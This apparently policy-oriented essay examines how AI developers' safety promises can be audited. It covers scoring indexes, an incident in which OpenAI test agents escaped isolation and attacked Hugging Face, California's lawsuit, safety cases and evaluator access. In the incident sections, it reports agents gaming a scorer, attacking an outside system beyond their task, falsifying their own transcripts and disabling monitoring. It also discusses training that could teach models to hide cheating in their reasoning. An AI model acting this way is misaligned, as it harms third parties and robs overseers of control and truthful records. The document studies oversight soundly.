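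| "Internal and external security testing" before release | Company staff and an outside group both finished testing each model before the public could use it | Dated test reports and the release date | The developer and the outside testers; the release date is public | One model released before both had finished |
| OpenAI aims "to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training" | No grader receives a model's reasoning | The text that each grader received | OpenAI | One graded attempt that included the reasoning |
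| "Appropriate safeguards" | None, until the developer says which safeguards it means | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The one-hour limit in the first row is invented. OpenAI's phrase sets no time limit, so an auditor would have to get the company to agree to one before the test or find one in its internal rules.

The norm about graders is the hardest of the three for an outsider to check, because no customer or victim ever sees what a grader received. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers also read the model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If the grader receives that reasoning too and gives lower scores when the model admits to cheating, the model may learn to cheat without admitting it, and developers would lose one of their better ways of detecting it.

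OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and it mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company for it but didn't treat the mistake as typical of its safety work, since Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. The same post applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, so even specialists who follow the subject closely couldn't tell from outside that OpenAI had made it too.

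These admissions are good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Other developers' silence is much weaker evidence that they have avoided the same mistake, since they may never have looked for it.

On a strict reading, OpenAI didn't break its norm, because it said that it *aims* to avoid grading reasoning, and a company can fail to do what it aims to do. Verbs such as "aim", "strive" and "intend" make the claim about what the company tried to do rather than what happened, so an auditor would need different records. A reasonable test would be whether OpenAI had an automatic check that should have caught the error, and whether anyone had switched it off. OpenAI now says it is working to improve its internal processes to prevent a repeat, which suggests that the old ones weren't good enough.

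A norm that requires "appropriate safeguards" is too vague for facts to show that a developer broke it. A developer criticised for releasing a model with one weak filter can reply that it judged one filter appropriate, and critics can't refute that with logs or dates.

Developers have a fair reason to avoid precise rules, which go out of date quickly. A company could keep broad wording in its public framework and, before each release, write a dated list of the safeguards it considers appropriate for that model. An auditor could then check the model against the list. The company could still list too few safeguards, but it couldn't wait until after the release to decide what the broad wording required.

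### Scoring companies from what they publish

Several groups have tried to use only public information to score how well developers keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

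The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, and security is the subject a careful company has most reason to say little about. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security.

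A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its commitments either. OpenAI earned its 83% largely by describing what it did, and the researchers could not check those descriptions against internal logs. They recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more topics and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+. Each grade combines judgements on several questions, such as whether a company has a good plan, whether it publishes enough and how its models do on safety benchmarks, so a reader can't tell from a C+ whether the company kept any particular promise.

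The questionnaire shows how much such scores can depend on the companies' word. In one round, the Future of Life Institute asked three developers whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release:

- xAI said no.
- OpenAI said yes for its o3 model, and named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, with the risks that each had examined.
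- Zhipu AI said yes, but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them.

OpenAI's answer is the easiest to check, because a reader can ask METR whether it tested o3, whereas Zhipu did not name its testers. Yet in the follow-up questions, Zhipu reported giving an outside tester more access than OpenAI did. It said the tester had continuous access for more than three weeks with no limit on queries, while OpenAI reported more than two weeks and a cap on queries. It is hard to see how Zhipu could know how long the access had lasted if it had yet to share the model. A grader who simply added up the boxes would have favored Zhipu's answer, even though it had the least evidence behind it.

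xAI's plain "no" is believable because it is unflattering, but it doesn't prove a breach. xAI wasn't among the companies that promised external testing in 2023. It did sign the Seoul commitments, which ask companies only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a way around this dependence on disclosure, in which an independent reviewer would go into a company and assess whether it follows its safety framework. They set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who might do the review, what information they would use, how they would judge compliance and what they would publish, but did not score any companies themselves. They expected such reviews to make companies comply more often and to reassure outsiders, and listed leaks, cost and damage to reputation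 as the main drawbacks.

Only a review of this kind could answer the hypothetical question about biological-weapons tests, because the reviewer could see both dates. Anthropic's yearly review of its procedures is a modest example. For most developers, the public still has only scores, which are a better measure of openness than of adherence to their own norms.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that kept its own records and could complain, which was an unusually hard test of OpenAI's claim of isolation.

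On 8 July OpenAI began a set of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By that evening some of them were exchanging messages. On 11 July a large group began attacking Hugging Face, and the attack wound down the next day after many of the agents' runs ended. This chronology comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published on 26 August. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

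Accounts differ about who discovered it. OpenAI's July notice credited its own security team with finding the anomalous activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, asserts that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true, since security staff may have seen something odd on the network without realising that the company's own agents were attacking someone. But only the second account bears on whether the monitoring worked. The records that would settle the question are the time and content of the first internal alert and the time of Hugging Face's message. OpenAI has the alert records, and Hugging Face should have a copy of its message.

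If California is right about the order of events, OpenAI's monitoring missed a lot of activity before the attack. More than two days before it, over 50 agents had found the shared message board, all within a few hours of the first message, and together had sent over a thousand messages. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out of the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

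### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders look into the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's unedited reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside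 their assigned task.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and the 70,000 messages on the board show that it failed. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require expert opinion or a theory of what the agents wanted. It took outsiders with access to the data to establish the scale of the failure, but once they had that access, there was little to dispute.

Their report covers monitoring in much less detail. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned repairs, earlier incidents in training, and a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues were also not asked to confirm the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which they didn't see before it came out. They could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. If a member of staff stopped them, that would be evidence that somebody was watching, but it would not be if the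 runs reached a time limit.

The investigation also exposed two problems with relying on a developer's records. The first set of data was incomplete, and the investigators could ask for more only because they noticed the gap. When they pointed it out, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a broader set, but a small part of the agents' activity was still missing. There were also over a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

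The other problem is that some agents had found ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages. All the cases they saw were small, but an auditor still can't treat a transcript as proof of what an agent did if the agent could alter it. Network logs kept on a separate machine, or a victim's records, would be safer evidence. According to the state's complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A norm on monitoring should therefore also require that the agents can't reach the monitor, and an auditor should test this.

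The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to go further. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. That narrower investigation might be enough to show whether a developer followed its own rules. In OpenAI's case, comparing the safeguards active on 8 July with those its rules required would answer most of the question.

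OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access and agreed with them on what they would examine. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* found the terms far too restrictive. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and he wanted the law to require it if companies wouldn't grant it after serious incidents. California had already begun to use its existing legal powers.

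### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading business statements. No court has tested any of the allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but has not yet proved them.

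Several of the California Attorney General's allegations concern OpenAI's own norms. He alleges that OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to hold them, when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. One of these norms is apparently in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to an AI-assisted summary, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for.

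The state could use records to disprove a claim of "continuous" monitoring by finding a single day on which agents ran and the monitor didn't. "Robust" is vaguer, closer to "appropriate", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue about it for years. The state's best case on this point would probably rest on "continuous" and on OpenAI's admission about gaps in its monitoring.

The allegation that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to prove than an allegation that it was careless. The state can show that a statement was misleading by comparing what OpenAI told its customers with what its engineers knew at the time, but to show carelessness it would need a standard of proper care, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. The possibility of being sued for misleading statements gives voluntary norms some legal force, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The suit's claim that OpenAI's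 culture put growth before safety is much harder to settle from records.

### More than 80 incidents

California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the exact number is unclear. The state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", and Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

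NPR reported that the figure is higher than both what OpenAI had disclosed to the public and what outside researchers had found. If the state has reported the admission correctly, part of the record was still missing after four months of company reports, press coverage and outside investigation, and it came out in response to a government's questions. This is perhaps the strongest argument for using legal powers rather than relying on voluntary disclosure.

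But the number can't yet show how often OpenAI broke a norm. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page for a second and 700 agents that attacked a company for days. It is also unclear whether those 700 count as one incident. Anthropic found four serious cases in its own records, but it was counting break-ins to outsiders' systems, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave twenty times as often.

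The four steps would help here too. The claim would be that an agent under test reached a system it had no permission to use, on a stated number of occasions. The record is OpenAI's incident log, which OpenAI holds. An outsider could go through the log and count such occasions using one fixed definition. California says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents. It also says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation.

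OpenAI rejects the state's framing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that OpenAI says it notified the affected organisations.

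Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This is a good argument against treating OpenAI as uniquely reckless, and it may help the company in court if the judge asks what a reasonable developer would have done. But it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies, because a company that promises continuous monitoring and doesn't do it has broken its promise even if other companies have done the same.

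OpenAI's better defence is that it has been fairly open. It published reports that embarrassed it and gave METR's investigators unredacted transcripts. It called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised "more isolated" test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If a state uses a company's own disclosures to punish it, other companies may disclose less. But this defence is weaker if OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents, as California says. The correspondence between the two sides should show whether it did.

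### What the court could establish

The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. It might count differently, for example by counting misleading statements, and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices. Either could matter far more to the company than the penalties.

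Four non-profit groups have brought a broader case under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and alleges that they have no reliable way to control their systems and that they know this. These allegations are also untested, and they will be harder to settle with records than the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies. A log can show that a monitor was off in July, but experts can only forecast whether any method could control future models, and they disagree.

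Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, as reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a formal answer from OpenAI, a motion to dismiss or a ruling. If the case gets past its first stages, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could then ask for the alert times from July, the incident log and the internal rules that OpenAI allegedly broke. If the parties settle before that, the public may never see these records.

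## Who sets the standard that a norm must meet?

Even if OpenAI convinced the California court that it had kept every safety promise at issue, its tests would have been safe only if those promises were good enough.

Developers set very different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies had followed their frameworks, but would need a standard that neither company wrote to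 judge which threshold was right.

| Source of the standard | Example | What an auditor could certify |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own safety framework | The company did what it promised |
| Consensus among experts or companies | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | The company has the required management procedures and uses them |
| A public authority | The EU's Code of Practice | The company took the required steps and justified the risk it accepted |
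| A numerical risk target | One core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation | The calculated risk is below the limit |

A developer that sets its own standard can also change it in response to its rivals' standards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, and an update to the framework added a clause covering the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause in 2025. If every company judged its safeguards by its competitors', the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, and each would still be following its own rules.

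### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO, the international standards organisation, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products can adopt it. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, the standard covers areas including leadership, staff competence, risk assessment, monitoring, audits and corrective action.

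To get a certificate, a developer would have to show, for example, that it has a procedure for assessing risks and corrects the faults its audits find. But it would decide for itself how much risk to accept. People have long joked that a factory could be certified under ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality, for making concrete life jackets, as long as it made them all to the same specification. This is a little unfair, because a working complaints procedure would soon reveal the problem. Complaints can also reveal common faults in AI products, but they would come too late if a product helped cause a pandemic.

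Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it is meant to help them demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore probably means much the same thing whichever certifier issues it, but it covers something easier to check than whether a model is safe. Auditors of frontier AI have no comparable standard yet. Developers can also cite ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach, which commits OpenAI to very little.

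### Rules from industry and government

The largest developers now want a common standard for frontier AI. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), around the end of the year without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes its main job as setting practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made in public.

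Shared benchmarks would let an auditor compare companies, and no single company could quietly rewrite them. But Li Jia reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that SAFA might also accredit the auditors. The companies would then influence both what auditors look for and who may be an auditor. Li also reports a worry that SAFA could shut competitors, especially developers of open models, out of writing the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, so SAFA's benchmarks would reflect agreement among three companies more than across the industry.

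In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body with closer ties to government. The companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and most of its board would be independent. It would test models before release, and this testing would be voluntary at first. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* contrasts this with Amodei's preference for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

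A government can also act without a public standard. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the White House probably had little to hide when it kept its later rulebook private, because the science isn't mature enough for anyone to certify a model as safe. But when officials block a release under an unpublished standard, no outsider can check whether they applied it fairly.

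The EU's Code of Practice is public and mainly sets duties about process. Companies that sign this voluntary code must analyse specified risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. They must also define measurable levels of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and must explain how they reached that judgement. An inspector could find that an analysis was missing or badly argued. But the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two signatories could accept quite different risks. The FRONTIER Act would have a licensed verifier judge adequacy, also without a numerical limit.

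### Risk targets in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century. The benchmark comes from safety goals that the commission adopted in 1986, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers use core damage as a stand-in for broader harm because it is easier to calculate than deaths in the neighbourhood.

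Engineers do the calculation by listing the ways an accident could unfold. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its last source of cooling fails one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one core-damage accident of this kind in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can identify and compare the total with the benchmark.

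Aviation regulators require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as no more than about one in a billion flight hours for each type of failure. Regulators started from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. They therefore set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and gave each an equal share. They admitted that the 100 was arbitrary, but the resulting limit still gave every manufacturer the same target.

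AI has no agreed equivalent of risk limits set per reactor-year or per flight hour, partly because nobody has settled which unit to use. AI risk could be measured per task, per model or per year, and a developer may run a million copies of one model at once. Engineers also know roughly how often generators and valves fail, but a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Some of the worst accident sequences depend on a person deciding to attack, which nobody can predict from equipment records.

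Developers haven't said how much risk they would tolerate either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies it covered had stated a limit combining severity and probability, or documented a process for choosing one. OpenAI and xAI say how many deaths they would count as severe harm, but not what chance of those deaths they would accept. They may be reluctant to publish that figure because they would be telling the public how large a chance of killing thousands of people they consider acceptable.

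A norm can set a narrower numerical limit, as in one of the paper's examples, which requires that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. By the rule of three, an evaluator could support that with about 300 representative attempts and no successes. But real attackers keep changing their methods until something works, so their attempts wouldn't resemble a fixed sample. OpenAI has also proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. And because perplexity measures ability, a limit on it would not show how likely an accident is.

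### How the frameworks compare with established practice

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that wrote *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used standards from nuclear power, aviation and finance to rate what developers promise. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of its ratings that July. In the December version, the researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, divided equally among four areas:

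| Area | What the researchers looked for | Median score | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how harm could happen | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated risk tolerance, with thresholds that follow from it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | Specific safeguards, with evidence that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
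| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, internal challenge and audit | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and G42 24%, while Cohere came last with 8%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which is ordinary practice in banks and requires no new science. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This gives SaferAI some interest in how that framework is rated, though it doesn't make the rating wrong.

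A company's rating depends heavily on the criteria used. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI read only the frameworks and rewarded firm, explicit promises, while AI Lab Watch also considered the companies' wider safety work. SaferAI also gave marks for having a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that was far too high. Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic earned one of the four best scores for promising to halt development, but dropped that pledge two months later in version 3.0 of its policy.

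The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic first, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. No company scored higher than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The scores are more useful for showing a company what its competitors have already done.

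### Safety cases

Older industries often require the company to argue that its particular system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a safety case as a report that makes this argument for a system in a given setting and supports it with evidence. A safety case for a training run might look like this in outline:

- **Claim:** No AI agent in this training run will break into an outside system.
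- **Argument:** An agent would have to escape its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) and then get through the barrier around the whole network. Monitors would pause the run before it could do both.
- **Evidence:** The company's strongest existing model tried to escape and failed, scans found no route to the internet, and in drills the monitors paused the run within a minute.

A critic can then challenge a particular step. The model in the escape test may be weaker than the one the training run will produce. The scans can find only routes that people know to look for, and the agents in July used a flaw that nobody knew about. The barriers may also fail together. If each has a one-in-100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, but if the same stolen password opens both, the chance is close to one in 100.

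On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", but it acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover how developers train models to behave and how they contain and monitor them. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

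OpenAI also wants a colleague to write a dissenting report looking for flaws in each safety case. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also for Wallstreetcn, auditors would get enough access to check the case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure that this would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out. On 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and cut its research cluster off from the internet.

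A safety case improves on a promise of "appropriate safeguards" because an outsider with access could test each piece of evidence. But someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". In nuclear power, a regulator can compare that argument with a public benchmark, but at OpenAI, senior managers decide what is acceptable, and they work for the company that wants to train the model.

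### When agreement is evidence

A panel of reviewers can be more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785 with what is now called the jury theorem. If five reviewers each judge a safety case correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that exactly three are right is about 20.5%, that exactly four are right 41%, and that all five are right 32.8%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single reviewer.

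The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all five read the same incomplete report, or would all lose a bonus if the model were late, they may all make the same mistake. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer. A majority can also be right less often than a single reviewer. If a risk is so unfamiliar that each independent reviewer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

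Unanimous agreement loses its value particularly fast when reviewers' views are not independent. If five independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, all agree, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1. If they instead share one view in half of all cases, and that view is right 80% of the time, the odds after a unanimous verdict fall to less than 6 to 1. That is not much better than the 4 to 1 for a single reviewer.

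OpenAI's vetoes have the same weakness. If each of its three reviewers independently spotted 80% of unsafe runs, at least one would veto 99.2% of them. If they all relied on the same faulty evidence, that figure could fall to 80%. The dissenting report should help, since it may give them something different to consider. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring found weaknesses that the company's own staff had left in place, which suggests that the danger is real.

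Agreement is more convincing when it goes against people's interests. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. They compete and stand to profit from speed, so their agreement is more convincing as evidence of danger than an agreement that their own safeguards were adequate would be as evidence of safety. But Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei's essay, so the three statements should not be counted as independent judgements.

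Defenders of expert consensus reasonably reply that dismissing all agreement among experts as groupthink would mean rejecting most of science. Engineers agree that a bridge will stand because they have learned the same facts about bridges, and nobody distrusts them for their shared training. People who build frontier models may agree about a safeguard for the same reason.

Shared knowledge and shared bias both produce agreement, so telling them apart requires other evidence. People who know more should make better predictions. Before a sandbox test, each reviewer could independently write down whether they expect an agent to escape. If insiders consistently predict better than informed outsiders, their consensus deserves more weight. It also helps to show the same evidence to people with similar expertise but different incentives, such as former employees or a rival's engineers. If they reach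 the same conclusion, the company's interests probably don't explain it.

A company could also plant errors to test whether its reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose it hides one error in each of 100 safety cases, and two reviewers each miss 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same error in about four cases. If they both miss the same 20, the second reviewer has added nothing. But the company can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of, so reviewers could pass this test and still all miss a flaw like the one in OpenAI's relay software.

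## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator who could only question OpenAI's models would have had little chance of finding the flaw in its relay software. The evaluator would have needed to examine the test environment, or at least run an agent inside it. Readers can learn little from a clean result unless they know what the evaluator could examine and how many of the findings the developer withheld from the published version.

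### What each kind of access can show

For several years, most outside evaluators worked by sending a model questions and reading its answers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders tested how long the model could work unaided, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, and how well it could hack or plan laboratory work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the original argument that auditors need more than black-box access. With black-box access, a tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out, and has to guess which prompts might make the model fail. White-box access also lets the tester use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, or retrain it briefly to see whether it still has an ability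 that it normally refuses to use. The paper also argued for access to things outside the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI needs several of these at once. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, all about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer. Each claim needs different evidence:

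- **Training did not encourage subversion.** Apollo needs training records. If graders rewarded a model for hiding its cheating, the records could show it, while the finished model's answers might look perfectly honest.
- **Strong tests do not provoke subversion.** Apollo can check this largely by querying the models, though a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.
- **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Apollo needs logs of what the models did for OpenAI's own staff.
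- **The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Apollo needs the models' raw chains of thought, and the monitoring system that is supposed to read them.

Logs help only if the evaluator can search them effectively. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and in ten of them an agent tampers with a safeguard. An evaluator who reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random has about a 3% chance of seeing any of the ten. If none of the 3,000 shows tampering, the evaluator can conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 1,000 of the million do. If the company picked the 3,000, a clean sample would be almost no evidence about the rest. An evaluator who could search all million with software would be much more likely to find the ten, and an engineer who remembered something odd happening in March could save weeks of searching.

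That is why evaluators want to talk to staff as well as read documents. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Evaluators working inside the companies for short periods have already found problems that queries would probably have missed. METR's *Updates* records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer and found, besides the trick for hiding hundreds of actions, a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

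But evaluators can have more material than they can read. After the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that output from the AI agents that helped with the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### One report on four companies

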